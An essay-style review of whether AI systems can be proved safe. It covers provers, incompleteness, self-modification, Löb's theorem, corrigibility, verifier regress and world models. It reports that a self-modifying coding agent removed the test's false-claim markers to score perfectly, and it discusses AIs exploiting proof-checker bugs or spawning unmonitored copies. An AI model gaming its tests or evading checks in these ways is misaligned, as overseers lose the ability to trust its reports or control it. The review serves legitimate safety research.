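Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described a prover called Terminator in 2006. It could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, and they used it on Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the computer. An annual competition, SV-COMP, now compares such tools on C programs. A tool may return "unknown". It loses 32 points for wrongly claiming that a program terminates and gains 2 for a correct claim.

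Language models can predict well whether the same programs terminate. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Oren Sultan and colleagues found that the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come just behind the best tool in the 2025 termination category. The models did worse on longer programs and often failed to give a valid justification for a correct answer. Such a prediction is evidence about a program, like a test result, and becomes a proof only if the model also supplies an argument that somebody can check.

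### Proofs about trained networks

Weights set by training are a harder case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on how often the answer was right. With four numbers, each from 64 possibilities, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove how accurate it is, but the proof would be very long.

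Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the model does its task. The model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use the weights to check how reliably each part of this mechanism works, without trying every combination of numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

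The main obstacle was noise, meaning small irregularities in the weights that are not part of any mechanism. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up as a model gets larger, until the bound is too weak to be useful. Wilson Wu and colleagues found a similar limit later in 2024 with networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks.

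These guarantees are also a weaker kind than the one for seL4. A model that is right on 95% of inputs may be wrong on any particular one, so a bound on accuracy does not prove that a system will never take a given action. Both studies also used networks that are tiny compared with a language model with billions of parameters.

### Finding a proof and checking one

In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A checker compares each line with the rules, which takes no insight and always finishes. Pérez-Acle compares such evidence to a receipt, which is quick to check but may take forever to find.

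No algorithm can determine, for every statement about programs, when to stop looking for a proof. It would have to calculate an upper limit on the length of the statement's shortest proof, if one exists. We could then decide whether any given statement has a proof by checking every text up to that length. For a strong enough system, that would let us solve the halting problem, because a program that halts always has a proof that it does, namely a record of its run.

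This difference between finding and checking makes it possible to deliver a program together with its proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this method, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "the program must read and write only its own area of memory".
2. The supplier sends a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out, from the code it received, exactly which statement needs a proof.
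4. A small checker confirms that the supplier's proof establishes that statement. If it does, the computer runs the program.

The recipient does not have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the statement in the third step changes and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still works, the altered program obeys the policy too. The supplier, however, has to avoid programs that are safe but too hard to prove safe.

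### Safe programs without a proof

Whatever proof system the supplier and recipient agree to use, some safe programs cannot be proved safe in it, provided that the system proves only true statements, is strong enough for arithmetic (so that it can describe the runs of programs), and has proofs that an algorithm can check. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and it follows from the undecidability of harm.

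Suppose that every harmless program could be proved harmless in the proof system. An algorithm could then confirm every harmless program, and no harmful one, by generating every possible text in order of length and checking whether each is a proof that the program is harmless. Running this algorithm alongside a search for harm would decide whether any given program is harmless, which no algorithm can do. So at least one harmless program can't be proved harmless in the system.

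We can also write down a harmless program that the proof system cannot prove harmless. The program, *p*, searches through all the system's proofs for one that *p* never does harm, and does harm if it finds one. If such a proof existed, *p* would find it and do harm, so the system would have proved something false. Since the system proves only true statements, there is no such proof, and *p* searches forever without doing harm. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives the same argument for machines that never stop.

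That paragraph proves that *p* is harmless. It does not contradict the theorem, because it assumes that the system proves only true statements, which the system cannot prove about itself. We could add that assumption as a new axiom, but the stronger system would have its own version of *p*. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of rules that takes *n* bits to write down leaves out a permitted program that is only about *n* bits long, since such a program has to contain little more than a copy of the rules.

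Gumbau Mezquita infers that any framework adequate for reasoning about an advanced AI must miss some genuine safety guarantees. That is correct, but the theorem does not show that any particular AI is among the programs whose safety the framework cannot prove. Gumbau Mezquita tries to make that connection by arguing that a general AI must contain arithmetic. But incompleteness is a property of the system used to write the proof, not of the program the proof is about. The standard axioms of arithmetic are incomplete, but they can still prove that the spending program stays within its budget.

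### How small can an unprovable machine be?

Mathematicians can now write out quite small machines whose behaviour the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle. These machines, such as the 748-state one that Blanchard and colleagues describe, search for a contradiction in those axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the search never ends, but the axioms cannot prove this.

Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit example in 2016, with 7,910 states. The smallest known now has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The record had stood at 432 states since August 2025, and fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to write a formal version of the argument. No machine with five or fewer states can have this property, because the proof of the fifth busy beaver value settled whether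 each of them halts. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

Nobody would deploy a machine that searches set theory for contradictions, and most mathematicians are confident that it would find none. A developer is far more likely to encounter a program like Antihydra, for which nobody has found a proof or shown that none exists. The developer often won't be able to tell whether there is a proof to find, because no algorithm can determine this for every statement.

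### What AI provers change

Little software has been proved correct, mainly because writing the proofs takes so much work, and AI is reducing that work. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language that automates much of the proving), 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean.

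In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in that language. The result includes a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy that theorem, so someone still has to read the specification carefully.

Progress in mathematics has been faster still. In February 2026, a participant in a Lean community (2026) discussion judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could prove busy beaver values almost up to the four-state case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. *Lean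 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That proof also settles the behaviour of some programs. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number $n \ge 1$,

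$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n.$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$. For $n = 12$, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Suppose a program searches for an exception and does harm if it finds one. An examiner can now certify that program as safe, but none could have done so before November 2026, even though every test would have suggested that it was safe.

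Someone relying on such a proof does not have to trust the AI that wrote it, because the checker examines every line. But the checker only confirms the statement it receives. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies the wrong theorem. This risk is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and many experts can read it, but a specification for an AI system could run to thousands of lines that few people have studied.

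The theorems also apply to AI provers, because an AI prover is itself a program. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers an AI verifier that always finishes and never approves a program wrongly. It constructs a program that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verifier approves it. The verifier cannot approve this program without being wrong, so it never does, and the program therefore behaves well without being approved. The paper extends the result to verifiers that answer partly at random.

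A second verifier could approve that program, but it would fail on a different one. Letting the AI keep adding axioms as it learns does not help either. If it adds them by following a program, the whole process is still one algorithm, so the theorem applies. If people supply the axioms, the guarantee is only as reliable as their judgement.

A developer who wants one safe program can often avoid designs whose safety cannot be proved. An AI that writes both the program and the proof can discard any version it cannot prove safe and try another. This works as long as some provably safe version can do the task. The AI cannot switch designs when it is asked to prove that a finished network is safe.

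## Can a proof cover a system that modifies itself, or be left to another AI?

A proof that a program is safe may no longer hold after the program rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita argues that lasting guarantees are impossible for a general AI because no algorithm can decide in advance whether a change will preserve its safety.

### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita gives every program a number and describes self-modification as a computable function $\Phi$. When program $x$ modifies itself once, it becomes program $\Phi(x)$. Theorem 7 asks whether a property $P$, such as safety, has the same status before and after the change, so that $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ either both have it or both lack it. No algorithm can decide this for every $x$, under these assumptions:

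- If two programs compute the same function, $\Phi$ turns them into programs that also compute the same function as each other.
- A program that runs forever on every input lacks $P$, and still lacks it after the change.
- Some program has $P$ and loses it in the change.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that a program keeps its status. If $\Phi$ treats programs that compute the same function alike, this property depends only on the function a program computes, so it is semantic. It is also non-trivial, because a program that runs forever on every input keeps its status and at least one other program does not. The property is therefore undecidable.

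Real code edits often have different effects on programs that compute the same function. For example, deleting the last line of two such programs will make them behave differently if that line is essential in one and redundant in the other. Without the assumption that $\Phi$ treats such programs alike, the theorem's conclusion can be false. If $\Phi$ turns one particular safe program $E$ into an unsafe one and leaves all others alone, an examiner only has to compare a program's code with $E$.

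Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that even if we know the current program has $P$, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will. This stronger claim does not follow from Theorem 7, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, $P$ is the property of halting on every input, and $\Phi$ turns each program into one that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. Every program that has $P$ loses it, so if we know the current program has $P$, we also know its successor won't, and the only hard part is finding out whether the current program has $P$.

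A different example does support the stronger conclusion. In it, an agent always outputs "hello", and its code includes the table of a Turing machine $T$ that it never uses. Its next update will turn it into the earlier program $B$, which does harm on some input if and only if $T$ halts. The agent is plainly safe now, but no algorithm can determine for every $T$ whether the update is safe.

The owner of the spending program in the previous section could replace the AI model inside it every day, and the total paid would still never exceed 100 units, because the proof assumes nothing about the model. The guarantee lasts as long as no change can reach the code that enforces the budget. This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that Theorem 7 need not apply when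 designers restrict the permitted changes, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

### Accepting only successors that are proved safe

In a more flexible design, the system can propose any new version of itself, but a fixed checker installs the version only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. If the first version is safe and the proof system proves only true statements, every later version will be safe too. The checker rejects any change that lacks a valid proof, so the design doesn't need an algorithm that can judge all possible changes.

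Gumbau Mezquita warns that a new version might start acting before anyone has finished checking it. The designers can prevent this by keeping the old version running until the check is complete, though this causes some delay.

The checker will also refuse some safe versions, because no sound verifier can approve every safe program. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show this for AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. For any certification method that never approves a dangerous agent, they construct a safe agent that the method fails to certify, much like the program *p* in the previous section. The agent repeats one harmless request forever, and would make a dangerous request only if the method certified it.

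Refusing that agent gives up nothing useful. The refusals matter more when useful changes are hard to prove safe, as they are for a large neural network, whose weights change in every round of training.

An AI might also start a second system instead of replacing itself. Two copies of the spending program, each limited to 100 units, can spend 200 between them without either exceeding its limit. Franco and Gershenson argue more generally that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. They cite experiments by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models. The specification therefore has to cover everything the AI starts.

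### Löb's theorem

A fixed checker limits what the system can improve. If an AI could also replace the checker, or build a successor that relied on its own proofs, it would need some assurance that those proofs were reliable. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces the same control problem as people do.

Suppose an AI acts only when a proof system $S$ proves that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The first AI cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will think of actions that its maker did not. It has to argue generally that any action the successor takes will be safe because $S$ will have proved it safe. This argument assumes that whatever $S$ proves is true.

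Martin Löb proved in 1955 that $S$ cannot generally justify that assumption. If $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true", then $S$ already proves $A$. A system that could vouch for its own proofs of every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency:

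1. Suppose that $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true".
2. Let $S^*$ be $S$ with "$A$ is false" as an extra axiom. $S^*$ then proves that $S$ does not prove $A$.
3. Adding "$A$ is false" to $S$ causes a contradiction only if $S$ proves $A$. So by proving that $S$ does not prove $A$, $S^*$ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, $S^*$ must be inconsistent. "$A$ is false" therefore contradicts $S$, which means that $S$ proves $A$.

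Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this problem the Löbian obstacle. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of highly similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obstacle is more troublesome than Franco and Gershenson's contrived agent because it affects an ordinary improvement, in which an agent builds a faster version of itself with the same standards of proof.

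An AI can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. For example, $S_1$ could be $S_0$ plus an axiom that whatever $S_0$ proves about safety is true, $S_2$ could add the same kind of axiom about $S_1$, and so on. An AI that uses $S_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $S_9$, but the tenth successor uses $S_0$ and has no weaker system in the series to pass on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

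Too much trust in successors causes a different failure. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that has to press a button eventually but has no deadline. If each version can rely on its successor to make sure the button gets pressed, each can leave the job to the next, and none ever presses it.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proofs, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this idea in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their simplest agent chooses a complete policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. They assume that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, by directly choosing the actions that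 the modification would have forced. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes one big decision and never has to trust a later one. Agents that decide separately for each observation can settle on a worse outcome. Suppose an agent receives $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, and so can end up with $5 instead of $10. The second theorem assumes that such traps do not arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change its goals, not that those goals are safe.

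### From proofs to tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that making it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for other changes. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. These proofs establish safety only if the utility function accounts for it. Löb's theorem also poses a difficulty, because the value of a new proof searcher depends on whether its proofs will be reliable.

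Jenny Zhang and colleagues thought that most changes to an AI's code can't, in practice, be proven beneficial. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the proofs with tests. A coding agent built on a language model edits its own code, but not the model's weights, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. It archives the versions that work, which can then become starting points for further changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems on the software benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%.

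Those scores measure programming skill, not safety, and a self-modifying agent can interfere with its own tests. In one experiment, agents lost points for claiming to have used a tool they had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims.

Adding more tests does not guarantee that they will catch a fault. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of programs in which version $t$ behaves correctly on inputs 0 to $t$ and wrongly on every larger input. If a tester adds one input for each new version, every version passes all its tests but is still faulty. The example is artificial, and anyone who read the code would notice the fault. But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes must miss similar faults, because it can inspect only a finite amount of behaviour. This is wrong, since a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs,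 as the correctness proof for the CompCert compiler does.

### Corrigible agents

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent with five goals, listed here from the highest weight to the lowest: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises the weighted total always waits for approval. This follows almost directly from the weights, because the reward for waiting is larger than anything the agent could gain by acting without permission.

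In longer games the agent can create new agents, which must inherit its goals. Nayebi derives an upper bound on the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, and the bound holds even if the agent has learned its goals slightly wrong. The inequalities stated as conditions for this bound can all hold only if the agent values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. The bound then multiplies the effect of any learning error by more than a billion over ten rounds. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for agents that look further ahead, but a cap would also shrink the differences in reward that keep the agent obedient.

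An attacker might overwrite the five goals, so Nayebi also asks whether an examiner could check an arbitrary agent after an attack. Proposition 4 states that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that idles unless a given Turing machine halts, much like *HaltHarm*. The result covers agents of any kind, with no time limit.

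Proposition 5 adds a limit of $H$ steps, where $H$ is at most polynomial in the length of the description of the agent and its environment. Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can then decide in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, whether the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly zero. The algorithm runs many simulations of the agent in its environment, adds random noise to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter.

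That procedure does not establish what the proposition states. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass. Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because an agent might misbehave very rarely. For example, an agent could toss coins to choose values for the variables in a 3-SAT problem and misbehave exactly when the values satisfy every condition. Its probability of misbehaving is zero if and only if the problem has no solution. An algorithm that did what Nayebi claims would therefore be a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists think impossible.

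The simulations can still provide evidence. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, an examiner can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 runs, provided that the simulated environment matches the real one. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, a single run of $H$ steps shows whether a violation will occur. In both cases the result covers only those $H$ steps, so the examiner must repeat the check before letting the agent continue.

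### Who verifies the verifier?

Handing the checking to another AI raises the question of who checks that AI. In 2017 Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" for the claim that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or intelligent agents. Part of his argument is that any verifier might be mistaken, so it needs a verifier of its own, which needs another, and so on.

Gumbau Mezquita states the regress as a theorem about a tower of AIs, each of which supervises the one below. According to the paper, a supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so Theorem 7 applies to it too. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. But a fixed program can audit an AI without modifying itself, and people can try to prove that program correct even though no algorithm can judge all possible supervisors.

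The auditor can also be less capable than the AI it audits, because a small program can check a proof that only a far more capable AI could find. The regress can then end with a program short enough for people to read and understand.

Jared Davis built a system of this kind, called Milawa, in a 2009 doctoral thesis. It starts with a simple checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most basic steps of reasoning. Ten more checkers follow, each accepting more powerful steps than the last. Level 1 can check Davis's proof that every statement Level 2 accepts also has a Level 1 proof. Level 2 checks a similar proof about Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, so someone who trusts Level 1 can trust all the others.

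Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because Davis only had to show that the later levels prove nothing that Level 1 could not. Davis did not have to prove within the system that everything Level 1 proves is true. An AI could make its own checker faster and more convenient to use in the same way, but it could not add new axioms without some other reason to believe them.

People still have to trust the program that checks the proof. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that users and developers had found about one critical bug a year in the proof checker Coq. An honest mathematician is unlikely to prove something false by stumbling on such a bug, but an AI searching hard for a proof that the checker will accept might find one and exploit it. Checking the proof with a second, independently written program makes such an exploit less likely to succeed.

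The checker also depends on the compiler that builds it and the hardware that runs it. The AI must not be able to alter the checker or replace the approved program with another. The axioms must be consistent, since any statement can be proved from inconsistent ones. The specification must also describe what people want, which no proof checker can confirm.

Gumbau Mezquita mainly targets proposals for supervising AI on tasks that nobody can specify so precisely. In one proposal, debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. A proof checker is little help with such tasks, because there is no formal statement to prove. Nayebi claims that no such protocol can certify safety for all agents and all time. This is true of any protocol that a computer can carry out, because such a protocol is an algorithm and the halting problem applies. Nayebi extends the claim to imaginary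 overseers that could answer questions no algorithm can, by giving the agents access to the same answers. The agents need this access because an overseer that could answer every halting question could judge agents that are ordinary programs.

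## What does a proof about a program say about the world?

A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but whether the program's output hurts anyone depends on people, machines and events outside the program. To prove that a system will not hurt anyone, we therefore also need a precise definition of harm and a model of how the world will respond. If either is wrong, the system could hurt someone despite the proof.

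### Harm as a named operation

Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assumption. Their proof uses a routine called *HarmHumans()*, which harms people by definition, and a Turing machine that harms nobody because it is "isolated from the external world".

The code of a real program does not identify which of its outputs are harmful. For example, the software in a medical pump sends a number to a motor, and the same number could relieve one patient's pain but stop another's breathing. Real computers are also affected by their physical surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

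None of this weakens the 2021 theorem, but it matters to anyone trying to prove a system safe, because they must deal with every output that could do harm in any situation the system might encounter. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a model of the world, we can verify only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

### A pump with a valid proof

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller once an hour. A neural network chooses each dose, and a short program reduces any dose above 2 mg to 2 mg. The specification is that the patient must never have more than 12 mg of the drug in their body.

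From the code alone, we can prove that the pump never orders more than 2 mg in an hour, whatever the network computes. To prove anything about the patient, we have to make some assumptions. Suppose that the motor delivers exactly the dose ordered, that the patient starts with none of the drug and gets it from no other source, and that the body clears at least 20% of it each hour. If $A_n$ is the number of milligrams in the body just after dose $n$, then

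$$A_{n+1} \le 0.8A_n + 2.$$

After the first dose, the body contains at most 2 mg. If it contains at most 10 mg after one dose, it contains at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 mg after the next. So the amount never exceeds 10 mg, and the pump meets its specification.

The pump might be connected to a patient with failing kidneys, whose body clears only 5% of the drug each hour. If the network orders the full dose every time, the amount in the body after $n$ doses is $40(1 - 0.95^n)$ mg. It passes 12 mg at the seventh dose and keeps rising towards 40 mg.

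The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the patient's body clears at least 20% of the drug an hour, and this patient's does not. A nurse could break a different assumption by giving an extra injection or loading a cartridge that is ten times too strong.

The designers could allow for patients who clear as little as 5% of the drug an hour, but they would then have to lower the maximum dose to 0.6 mg. A patient who clears 20% would never have more than 3 mg in their body, which might not relieve the pain.

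The specification can also be wrong. A level of 12 mg might be dangerous for someone who has taken a sleeping pill, and a pump that never delivers any painkiller would meet the specification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs, called "guaranteed safe AI", that make these assumptions explicit. Each has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how reliably the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. For the pump, the assumptions about the motor and the patient are the world model, and the 12 mg limit is the specification.

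A world model can describe a range of possibilities, such as "at least 20%", instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The verifier then has to cover the whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and understandably.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The 2 mg limit on the pump's orders comes close to this, since it holds for every patient.

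If a model might be wrong, the guarantee has to allow for that. Suppose that the probability of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. A system that provably meets its specification according to the model will then meet it in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a million and each step takes a second, this guarantees at least a 92% chance of success over a day, but only about 7% over 30 days. The true chance may be much higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm. But ε has to come from measurement or judgement, because it can't be derived from a proof about the program.

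Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checking the assumptions while the system runs. Their example is a self-driving car whose world model covers certain roads, weather conditions and kinds of behaviour by other drivers. If the car's monitors detect that it has left those conditions, a backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup follows fewer rules and relies on weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

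Some proponents of safety proofs anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and modeling the world makes those beliefs explicit so that other people can challenge them. They also argue that an AI could carry out dangerous plans reliably only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI might succeed by adjusting its plan as events unfolded, and it would need only one plan that worked, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything that could go wrong.

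### Proofs built into hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed building proof checkers into the infrastructure that AI depends on. Powerful chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed agreed rules. Drones and DNA-synthesis machines would require a proof of safety before acting. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and proofs.

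Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem and do not discuss Rice's theorem. By the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

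This inference is correct for a fully described finite computer, mainly because the computer is finite. An examiner could in principle follow every possible run, and if none broke the rule, the record would be a proof. The inference fails for a machine with unlimited memory. The earlier program *p*, which searches for a proof of its own safety, is harmless even though the proof system cannot prove that it is, so an attacker has no flaw to find.

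Even for a finite computer, the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to write down, so a failed search for a proof is weak evidence that a system has a flaw. The argument also covers only the computer, not the patient connected to it.

Omohundro addressed undecidability in a reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He answered that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". CSER had given essentially the same answer to the 2021 paper.

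Tegmark and Omohundro answer the question of how anyone could specify "Don't harm humans" by saying that much easier specifications would already be valuable. For example, a specification could require a computer to refuse access to anyone without valid credentials, or an AI program to stop working after a certain date.

A system can satisfy even a simple specification without being secure. If a program is proved to admit only users with valid credentials, it will still admit a thief with a stolen password. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that no missile could launch without the correct code would have been valid throughout that period, even though the code was easy to guess.

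In an online discussion of the proposal *Provably Safe AI*, one commenter objected that nobody can define "virus", "terrorist", "help" or even "dog" in terms of an AI's inputs and outputs. To specify which images show a dog, the best anyone can do is train a neural network to recognise dogs and use its outputs as the definition. Proving that a second network gives the same outputs as the first would then be useful only if the first identifies dogs correctly.

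Omohundro replied that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The first rules could be machine-checkable versions of ones people already follow, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. This works well for rules about a system's own actions, like the 2 mg limit. But his coarse rules also include one that robots and cars should not harm humans, the same requirement that was hard to specify before.

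As a partial solution, Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing the specification for the whole system instead of for each part. For example, we can require that a car never hit a pedestrian, even if we don't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. But a proof that the car meets this requirement must assume something about how reliably the camera detects pedestrians.

### How much of the world can anyone model?

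Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term, because nobody can model the most serious threats accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

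Biology is even harder. Dickson thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

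A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA-synthesis machine can make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do give that example, and a machine could check each order against a list without modelling the human body. But they also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a stated limit. Tegmark and Omohundro want to block any biochemical design that is not "provably safe for humans". Dickson's criticism applies to both these more ambitious goals.

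Omohundro also replied that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary human experience. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. But missing laws of physics are probably not the main obstacle. Nobody can calculate a patient's response to a drug from particle physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine. Engineers rely instead on approximations and measurements, each of which adds an assumption to the proof.

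Imperfect models can still make engineering much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders rarely face an intelligent opponent looking for what their model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro designed their proposal for situations with such an opponent.

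The problem also arises when everything is software. Another commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends only ordinary requests over the internet, but sends them in a sequence that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. A proof that this can't happen would need a world model that describes every server the program might contact. Forbidding the program to send anything would also prevent it, but would make the program useless.

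Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, though they list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

### Does alignment have a fixed target?

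Even with a perfect world model, we would still have to decide which outcomes to require. Großmann argues that human values do not provide a single, fixed target for AI. People disagree about what an AI should do, it is hard to find out what they want, and their wishes change. Using AI may also change what people want, which Großmann calls "performative target shift".

In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same ability could also help someone cause harm. A world model could allow for this possibility in advance, but an AI that refused any work that a future pathogen might make dangerous would be of little use in medicine.

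Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer these problems by proposing that society decide collectively what level of risk is acceptable, and by allowing a verifier to use several specifications at once if people are unsure which is right. Großmann considers a similar proposal, to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process, and replies that someone must then define what makes a process fair. Großmann also objects that the guarantees in guaranteed safe AI depend on the chosen specification and world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is about whether a model can be accurate enough in an open and changing environment.

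Großmann agrees that AI can sometimes meet narrow requirements. Changes to these requirements are not a serious problem. If doctors lowered the pump's limit from 12 mg to 9 mg, the designers could reduce the maximum dose to 1.8 mg and repeat the proof.

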